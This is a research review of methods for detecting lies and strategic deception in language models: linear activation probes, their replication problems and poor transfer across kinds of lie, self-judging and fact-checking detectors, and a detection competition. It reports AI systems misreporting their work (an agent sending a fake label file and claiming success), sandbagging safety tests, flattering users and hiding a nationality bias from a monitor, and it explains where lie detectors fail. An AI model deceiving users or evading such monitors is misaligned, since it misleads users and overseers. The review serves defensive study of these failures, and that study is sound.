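A perfect truth probe would flag lies, but also fiction, quoted mistakes and the wrong options in a quiz, because the model represents all of them as false. Researchers therefore tried to find a signal specific to lying. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, defined a model's lie as a false statement that it makes when it has an incentive to, although it demonstrably "knows" the truth. They asked the model a fixed set of unrelated questions after the suspected lie and trained their detector on the answers, not on activations.

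The best-known activation probe for this purpose comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in role-playing scenarios, in a simulated trading job where the model concealed insider trading, and on deliberate underperformance in safety tests. Two later studies rebuilt the probe and describe the method: Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, and Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The method has five steps:

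1. Take a factual statement and make two copies. Put an instruction to be honest before one copy and an instruction to be deceptive before the other.
2. Cut off the last five words of the statement and record the activations of the last five remaining tokens. The cut leaves open whether the sentence will end truthfully.
3. Fit a logistic regression on a single layer to separate the two sets of activations. For Llama 3.3 70B, Casademunt and colleagues used layer 22.
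4. Score a new response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of responses in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers.

The two copies contain the same words and differ only in the preceding instruction. If that instruction puts the model into a deceptive state, the activations may reflect that state, and the probe may later detect it when the model makes up its own lie.

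The reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method described in the paper averages the scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code pooled the tokens from all responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. With the method described in the paper, detection on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

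The drop is surprisingly large, and it is surprising that detection fell at all, because averaging smooths out extreme tokens and so would normally lower the threshold and raise detection. Response length may explain the drop. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring near 0, and the other two have three tokens each, scoring 4 throughout one response and 5 throughout the other. Only 6 of the 19,606 tokens score high, so a threshold set on the pooled tokens stays near 0. But 2% of the responses average 4 or more, so a threshold that flags at most 1% of responses must be at least 4.

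Casademunt and colleagues got a third figure when they rebuilt the probe for the same model and role-playing data. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and detected 86.7% at a 1% false positive rate, which they considered a match for the original. Three implementations of nearly the same probe therefore give 73%, 87% and 96%. According to Cooney and colleagues, the 2025 paper warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as using another layer, could greatly affect detection. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also judged that their probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

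A more serious problem is that the probe may not detect lying at all. The labels in its training pairs record whether the instruction was deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes of this kind on a model's own responses in a game and found that they did not rank actual lies consistently. A separate control used inserted responses that stated no value, so they could not differ in whether the model was lying. Probes on those responses still separated honest instructions from deceptive ones. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC because it detects a trace of the instruction, which would not help with a model that lies without being told to.

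Cooney and colleagues also trained the 2025 probe separately on each of 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then had it answer them again under one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lies, through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest responses not flagged, on which guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.84, with a range from 0.64 to 0.95. Because the prompts again asked for the lies, these scores could also partly reflect the prompts. On models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning, the probe's median was 0.52.

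The same test compared the probe with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation without the prompt that had encouraged honesty or lying. Many of the models write out their reasoning before answering, and the judge could read that too. For GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models in the test, the judge scored 0.98 and the probe 0.91. For Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84. A wrong trivia answer without reasoning could just as easily be an honest mistake, so the judge had little evidence of lying. The probe is most useful in cases like this, where the lie can't be detected from the text.

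Changing the training instructions had unpredictable effects. Cooney and colleagues replaced the original pairs with a more varied published set intended to cover more kinds of deception, and the median score fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The score for Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, while the score for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

### Model size and the number of directions

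In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write persuasive arguments for answers to multiple-choice exam questions, some for the correct option and some for a wrong one. They then tested whether a logistic regression could tell the two kinds of argument apart from the model's activations at the last token. Four of the models were ordinary Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, with 1.5 and 7 billion, had extra training to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1.

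Probes were more accurate on larger models. Those on the 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance, those on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter chat models reached 70% to 80%, and the one on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached about 90%. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers and highest about two thirds of the way through the model.

The arguments themselves may explain part of this trend. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but small models' misleading arguments may still have differed less from their honest ones than larger models' did.

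Cooney and colleagues' wider test supports the general trend that probes do better on more capable models. They measured capability with an index built from benchmark scores. Parameter count alone was a much rougher guide to probe performance. Among the Qwen3 models, the probes' balanced accuracy was 0.64 at 4 billion parameters, 0.87 at 14 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. On the newer Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, it was 0.89.

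Boxo and colleagues also asked how many directions carry the information. They fitted a probe with weights $w$, and then removed its direction from every activation $x$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After this step, that probe gives every example the same score. The researchers then fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until no new probe could beat chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion Qwen model, and nearly 100 for the 14-billion Qwen model and the 7-billion reasoning model.

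These results do not show that a large model has 100 separate ways of being deceptive. Each round removes only that probe's estimate of the useful direction, and an estimate from limited data is imprecise. Suppose there is one true direction, with length 1, and the fitted direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Removing the fitted direction leaves a piece of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, so most of the signal remains for the next probe to find. Arguments for wrong answers may also differ from honest ones in several ordinary ways, such as vagueness or strained wording, and each of these could add its own directions.

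This result means that deleting a single "deception direction" from a large model's activations would leave plenty for another probe to detect, and perhaps for the model to use. Boxo and colleagues note that their method, asking a model for a wrong argument, may not capture true deception.

### An honest and a dishonest version of the same model

Another way to get examples of dishonesty is to train a model to be dishonest. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Zolfaghari then tested whether a probe could distinguish the honest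 version's activations from the dishonest version's.

The probes separated the two versions almost perfectly, with an AUROC that reached 1.000 within the first three layers for four of the models and 0.9997 at layer 23 for the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to 0.5, and a probe given only the length of the response also performed at chance. Without retraining, the probes separated the two versions on exam questions from another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Pythia and above 0.99 for every other model.

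But all the honest activations came from one set of weights and all the dishonest ones from another, so a probe could separate them just by detecting which version of the model produced them. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning two further versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe told those two apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, starting from the first layer. Fine-tuning alone therefore changes the activations enough to produce the main result. The usual controls couldn't have revealed this, because the difference doesn't depend on length and disappears when the labels are shuffled.

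Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the fine-tuning trace, because the direction that separates the control versions is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the honest and dishonest versions (the average cosine was below 0.05). This is weak evidence, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. The honest and dishonest versions also have their own fine-tuning trace, which may point in a different direction from the trace between the control versions. The test therefore rules out a single shared trace, but it can't show that the honesty direction is free of any trace.

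The results from before fine-tuning are more informative because a single set of weights processed both the correct and the incorrect answers, so no such trace could exist. The AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84, so differences between the answers alone can produce a score in that range. The rise to nearly 1 after fine-tuning could come from learned dishonesty, the trace, or both. To find out, one could train several honest and several dishonest versions, fit the probe on some, and test it on the rest.

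Two further experiments gave little evidence of an honesty direction. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. The rewording may not be the only cause, because the fine-tuned versions may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. Adding the direction to the honest version's activations changed its error rate only slightly and erratically, and the text often became repetitive at the strengths tested.

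Even a clean result would have provided little evidence about lying, because the dishonest version learned to produce wrong answers and the experiment does not show that it still represented the right ones. Zolfaghari calls this "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the model represented its answers as false.

### Models trained to censor

Casademunt and colleagues found models that give false answers despite having the correct information, without researchers setting them up to do so. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often answer questions on these subjects falsely, but sometimes answer them correctly.

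The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, to compile more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers. Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honest behaviour, none of them about China, it gave 73%, so the extra facts must already have been in the model.

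For the lie-detection test, the researchers counted a response as truthful if it met two criteria: a grading model rated it above 50 out of 100 for honesty, and it included more than half of the facts without contradicting any. They counted responses that failed both as untruthful and excluded those that met only one. Excluding these mixed cases makes the test easier than real use, where an answer can be partly true.

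The researchers compared six detectors. The first, GPT-4.1 mini, provided an estimate of the best achievable score. In two others, the censored model judged its own response. One presented the response as another model's work, and the other asked the model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. Two more, left out of the table below, put the same questions to a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty. The fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on the smaller model and lowered it on the larger one. The last detector was a linear probe trained on 306 pairs in the style of the 2025 study, all on unrelated facts. They tried ten pairs of instructions and every layer, and set the threshold for 1% false positives on Alpaca.

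| Detector | Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Own response, shown as another model's | Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Direct question about its own response | Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Linear probe | Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
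| Own response, shown as another model's | Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Direct question about its own response | Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

On Qwen3-32B, the probe wrongly flagged 43% of the truthful answers to sensitive political questions, although its threshold flagged only 1% of responses to everyday requests. Such questions evidently raise the probe's score even when the answer is true. An operator who tested the threshold only on ordinary conversations would not have discovered this.

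The probe looks much better on the smaller model, but the evidence is thin. Judging from the false positive rates, this model probably gave only about 31 clearly truthful responses, so a rate of 3.2% would mean one wrong flag. In earlier checks on ten development questions, the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both models. Ten questions are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to rely much on the 82.7%.

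Asking the model worked about as well or better when it was told to judge its response as if another model had written it. Qwen3-32B was 86.3% accurate when asked this way. Asking directly about the model's own response worked less well on both models. When asked directly, the smaller model admitted to inaccuracies in 52% of its truthful responses and only 21% of its untruthful ones, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps its training affects what it denies about its own responses but not how it judges someone else's text.

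In this case the knowledge was hidden from the user, but it was easy to get the model to state it without a probe. The probe's advantage is that it uses less compute, because a judgement in words often means generating a long response. More interestingly, a probe trained on sentences about topics such as blue whales was better than chance at picking out false claims about Chinese politics, which suggests that censored models still represent whether those claims are true. However, the labels record only whether a response was accurate, so some of the false answers may be things the model has learned to repeat without representing them as false at that moment.

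### Reading another model's transcripts

*AgentDecept* studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, rather than models that only answer questions. The agents worked in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. Partway through, they came under pressure from something such as a notice from a superior, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

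A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The judge rated Gemini 3.1 Pro as misleading the user in 24.8% of the tasks it could decide, and Claude Opus 5 in none.

The developers of the most capable agents don't release the weights, so outsiders can't record the agents' activations. The researchers instead fed transcripts of Gemini agents to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations at layer 27. The probes pick up how GLM represents a Gemini report that contradicts the earlier tool results. They have no access to whatever Gemini represented when it wrote the report, so the method is closer to a second check of the transcript that takes little compute than to a lie detector. The probes can only be as good as GLM's understanding of the transcript and the judge's labels.

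The probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 18.9% of the falsified transcripts. Pairing each of the 37 falsified transcripts with each of the 295 others gives 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe ranked about 229 of them in the wrong order.

At the 1% threshold, the probe caught 7 of the 37 and missed the other 30. Any harmless transcript that scored above the threshold also scored above all 30 of those, so it accounts for 30 wrongly ranked pairs. Seven or eight such transcripts would explain the entire shortfall in AUROC. They are under 3% of the harmless transcripts, so they hardly affect AUROC, which averages over all pairs. But they have the highest scores of the harmless transcripts, and a strict threshold has to be higher than nearly all of those scores.

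Detection rose to 56.8% at a false positive rate of 2% and to 100% at 5%. Most of the falsified transcripts must therefore score just below the strictest threshold. On these figures, the detector is excellent for an operator who can accept 5% false positives but poor for one who needs 1%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is per turn, but the detection rates are per transcript. Agents in this benchmark take 16 turns on average, so if errors were independent across turns, a 5% rate would flag 56% of harmless transcripts. The high AUROC implies that the share flagged in testing was much lower, but an operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate per task before relying on the detector.

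With only 7 of the 37 falsified transcripts caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. A combined detector that also looked for concealed facts and evasive wording did worse, with an AUROC of 0.943 and a detection rate of 74.4% at the 5% threshold. Only two more transcripts counted as positive for this detector, so *AgentDecept* provides very little evidence on whether probes can detect an agent that misleads by leaving something out.

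## Why a probe trained on one kind of lie misses others

A linear probe uses a single direction, learned entirely from the difference between its two classes of training examples. If other lies differ from honest answers in some other way, the probe can fail to separate the two or even score the lies as more honest. This is the main obstacle to using probes as general lie detectors.

### What the training contrast teaches

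Suppose that in dataset A the average activation for lies differs from the average for honest answers by $g + s_A$. Here $g$ is common to all lies and $s_A$ is peculiar to that dataset, such as the trace of a role-play prompt. A difference-in-means probe then has the direction $w = g + s_A$. In dataset B the difference is $g + s_B$. If $g$ is perpendicular to both peculiar parts, the probe's average scores for lies and honest answers in B differ by:

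$$w \cdot (g + s_B) = \lVert g \rVert^2 + s_A \cdot s_B$$

If $g$ has a length of 1 and each peculiar part has a length of 2, the gap on the probe's own dataset is 5. If $s_B$ is perpendicular to $s_A$, the gap shrinks to 1, and ordinary variation between answers may hide it. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are 120 degrees apart, the gap is −1 and the probe ranks lies below honest answers. The early truth probes failed in this way on negated statements.

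In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the 2025 strategic-deception probe on Gemma 2 9B, changing the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

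This is expected, because only the instruction differs between the two classes. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but a trace of the instruction, like the one *The Truth Was Never Gone* found, could explain the result equally well.

### Liars' Bench and the kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all generated by four open models, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). The lies can be about the world or about the model itself, such as what it knows, and the datasets differ in whether the prompt encourages lying.

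The benchmark's main probe, the Mean Probe, is trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and averages over the response. The table gives its AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B at layer 20, and the scores Al Zami and colleagues got by training a probe the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model.

| What the model lies about | Who wants the lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | The prompt | 0.95 | 0.97 |
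| A property of itself, in a game of persuasion | The prompt | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Its own insider trading | The prompt, through pressure | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | Nobody | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | Nobody | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | Nobody; fine-tuning taught it to deny this | 0.45 | 0.52 |

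At layer 20, the probe does very well on the three kinds of lie that a prompt encourages and worse than chance on the rest. This is consistent with the probe having been trained on contrasting instructions. Moving to layer 40 greatly improves detection on one dataset but greatly worsens it on another. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer hardly mattered, but they compared only a few layers, and their validation data contained no denials of knowledge.

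The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 are denials such as "I do not know the answer", while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that gives denials high scores will therefore look excellent on this dataset, and one that gives them low scores will rank most lies below most honest answers, even if neither detects lying.

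The layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to everyday requests. It scored the lies above the honest answers in the same dataset but below the highest-scoring everyday answers.

To find out whether a better probe would solve the problem, Moustafa and colleagues compared seven types of probe at two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using four of the benchmark's datasets. The table gives the shallower layer first.

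| Probe | Denies knowing the user's gender | Denies hazardous knowledge | Average over four datasets and both depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Difference in means | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Two directions, for truth and for negation | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Repeated fitting and removal of directions | 0.41, 0.55 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.47 |
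| Quadratic, with products of pairs of entries | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Reads a prefilled "No" to "Was your last response deceptive?" | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Trained on half of the test dataset itself | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.93 |

Every probe trained on other data has an average AUROC below 0.5. A more flexible probe doesn't help, because it fits the same unsuitable contrast more closely. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, but the operator could find out that they need reversing only by labelling lies of the kind the probe misses.

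The last row shows that something in the activations separates the classes within each dataset. That signal may not be dishonesty, because a probe trained on the test dataset can also learn incidental cues that distinguish the classes there, such as the wording of a denial.

Lies of omission are harder still to test. Moustafa and colleagues drew 1,000 extra training examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They started with fabrications alone because a fabrication contradicts a fact, while an answer that omits something often can't be compared with a full truth. They found that the kind of lie in the training data substantially changed what the probes could detect. EleutherAI (2026), an open research group, similarly notes that AI agents on long tasks can mislead by leaving things out or distorting a report without making any one clearly false claim.

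### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model could have a general representation of truth even if probes fail to carry over, because a probe trained on one kind of data may not find the general direction. They propose that a model has directions of every degree of generality, including some that work for all kinds of truth, some for a few and some for only one.

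The researchers wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. They also added two unusual kinds of lie. For flattery, they asked the model science questions neutrally, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. In the other dataset, the prompt said "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as the lies.

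On Llama 3.3 70B, logistic probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on flattery and on the reversed expectations. A probe trained on the reversed expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Flipping its predictions would raise that to 0.72, so the probe was partly detecting literal truth under the opposite label.

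A single probe trained on all the datasets together then performed well on each, about as well as the best separate probe. So one direction does work across these domains. It has to give a true statement a low score in an ordinary context and a high score after the prompt to be dishonest, so it can't represent literal truth alone.

#### Evidence for specific and general directions

Ying and colleagues separated information about truth that all domains share from information specific to one domain. Like Boxo and colleagues, they repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction from the activations, first using all domains together and then using subsets of them. Probes fitted to the remaining activations were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others, so some information about truth is specific to one domain.

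The general direction was less useful for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, adding domain-specific directions to a smaller Llama model raised its preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These small effects suggest that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can read but that the model doesn't use as such when it chooses an answer.

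The researchers also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and test data with covariance $\Sigma$, it is:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the probes' directions. But if probe B is nearly perfect on its own dataset, any probe whose scores agree with B's must also do well there. The correlation explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but calculating it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so operators can't use it to predict failure on a kind that nobody has collected.

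Training as a chat model seems to make flattery harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on flattery in Llama 70B before chat training and 0.62 after it. For the 8B model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. All of these scores are too low for use in a monitor.

#### New kinds of lie

Joint training can find one direction that detects every kind of lie in the training set, but that direction may still miss new kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested detection of new kinds of lie, using fine-tuned language models instead of probes. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of their lie types to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, then tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than prompting the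 model without fine-tuning. Adding more types to the training set did not help.

Training on one kind of lie helped detect another when the two were similar on the surface. Training on cases where a model denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters helped with cases where it deliberately played chess badly, because both involve claiming an inability. Training on false facts did not help with role-play. So the problem is not limited to linear probes, and a general direction fitted to a dozen known kinds of lie may still miss a new kind.

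### Proposed remedies

Researchers have tried to solve this problem by training a separate probe for each kind of deception, restricting a probe to the parts of the activations that carry over from one kind to another, and building directions without labelled lies. These approaches differ mainly in what an operator has to know in advance.

#### A probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 instruction pairs, 16 for types of deception (such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth) and seven as controls. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's own responses. The probe from the original instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. When they picked the best specialised probe for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

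The gains were largest where the original probe performed worst. On one set of lies from the MASK benchmark, a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On deliberate underperformance, concealment pairs helped most, raising the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657.

But the researchers chose those probes by looking at the test scores. The best of many noisy scores will exceed the baseline even if no probe is truly better matched, so 0.797 is a ceiling, not an estimate of performance in use. The matched probes also often beat the original one on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception beforehand, and this is better evidence that matching helps. Matching suits an operator with a specific worry, such as a model hiding its abilities, but it doesn't help against a kind of lie the operator hasn't thought of.

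#### A subspace that carries over

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, keep the training data the same but restrict the probe to part of the activation space. They trained on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested on two insider-trading datasets and one of deliberate underperformance. They found the 100 principal components of the training activations, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe fitted to all the entries of the original activation vectors scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on underperformance.

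They then added components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 15 components for the first dataset and 14 for the second, the scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83. The training data therefore contained a direction that carries over, but ordinary fitting missed it. The components an ordinary probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that carried over.

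This search needs labelled lies from the new dataset, which an operator wouldn't have. The researchers instead showed a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to rate how general the contrast seemed. Using the 19 components with top ratings in two runs raised the first score to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search's score, and the second to 0.662, closing 25%.

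This addresses the problem more directly, because it is meant to remove the peculiar part $s_A$ without data from the new kind of lie. But the evidence covers one model, one layer and one training set, and 0.662 is still poor.

#### Persona and knowledge directions

Al Zami and colleagues build two directions without using labelled lies. For the persona direction, they have a model role-play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtract the model's average activation in the honest roles from its average activation in the deceptive ones. They took eight deceptive and seven honest roles from earlier work and added four characters who deny knowing things they know and six honest counterparts.

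At layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899 over five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer. The direction also clearly beat the probe on Gemma 3 27B and matched it on Mistral, but it failed on Qwen2.5-72B, with an AUROC of 0.441. The gain from the ten added roles is weak evidence that those particular roles matter, because adding random roles to a random set of characters gained as much about one time in six.

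A stricter test used only replies of exactly "I do not know the answer" to hazardous questions. On Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. The persona direction scored 0.721 on them, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. Its earlier scores on lies about knowledge had therefore mostly reflected the wording of the replies.

The knowledge direction is meant for this case. The researchers took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and subtracted one set's average from the other's. The scores on the identical denials are below, with the upper edge of the random range.

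| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The replies are identical and only the questions differ, so the direction might be tracking how hard a question is for models in general. EleutherAI tested how well false denials can be identified from the question alone. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and put the same denial after each. Three other language models, with no access to Gemma's activations, picked out the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether one of those models could answer the question itself worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs also scored 0.779 on Llama's identical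 denials, about the same as the knowledge direction.

Al Zami and colleagues then added the two directions together. On Llama, the sum did no better on average than the persona direction alone, and it caught fewer lies at strict thresholds. At a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the persona direction caught 47% of lies, the sum 38% and the ordinary probe 32%.

### The Aletheia's Quest competition

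In the summer of 2026, Cadenza Labs' competition *Aletheia's Quest* tested detectors on lies that their builders had not seen. According to the announcement (Cadenza Labs, 2026), nine independent teams would produce the datasets, and the ranking would use the average AUROC over the held-out ones. Competitors could enter a track where they could only read the conversation and question the model, or one where they also had access to its activations. The models were versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3, some of them fine-tuned to lie.

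According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of the held-out track with access to activations asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript and scored that judgement, rather than relying on a probe. Casademunt and colleagues had found that a similar approach worked well on censored Chinese models.

Al Zami and colleagues fixed their procedure before looking at any test data. They then ran their own detectors on eight of the ten held-out datasets and worked out where each detector would have ranked among the 30 published entries.

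| Detector | Mean AUROC on eight datasets | Place among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.784 | 5th |
| Persona direction | 0.705 | 11th |
| Persona and knowledge directions together | 0.657 | 16th |

The ordinary probe beat both directions meant to improve on it, which counts against the claim that directions built without labels generalise better. When the researchers included the models' written reasoning, the persona direction's score rose to 0.799 and the combined detector's to 0.758. On one fine-tuned model, the combined detector scored 0.189, so it ranked most lies below honest answers.

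Fifth place is respectable for a single weighted sum, but the comparison may overstate how well it did. Al Zami and colleagues recorded activations with each model's fine-tuning applied, and it isn't known whether competitors working with the Qwen models could do the same.

EleutherAI came close to the top of both public leaderboards, which used separate validation data. It scored 0.945 on the track with activations and 0.926 on the one without, while the organisers' example probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64 on the same data. Its main method had a small trusted model answer the question itself, list the claims in the suspect model's reply and check them. The method used a linear probe only when a transcript included tool use and no checkable claim. EleutherAI later ran five of its probes on a wider collection of 28 datasets, and each probe ranked lies below honest answers on at least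 one dataset.

The gap between the two tracks may be small partly because many of the lies contradicted common knowledge, so another model could catch them by fact-checking. Fact-checking would not catch a lie about information that only the suspect model has.

### Whether the labels are right

All these scores depend on the examples labelled as lies actually being lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. The label is correct only if the model acted to influence what somebody believes, and a much simpler process can produce the same output.

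Research on animals provides a scale of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance alone. A dog that wants to play may whine at the door, and its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Distinguishing the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's requires changing the situation. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

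Language models present the same ambiguity. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of using harsher wording for some nationalities. A test that mixes plans with habits can overrate a detector of habits and underrate even a perfect detector of plans.

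It is also unclear whether a model is lying when it role-plays or when a prompt changes what it believes, as in the cases of the secret service agent and Gemini posing as Qwen. This doubt weakens negative results as well as positive ones. If a model had little confidence in its first answer and a user's claimed expertise changed what it believed, agreeing with the user was not a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it.

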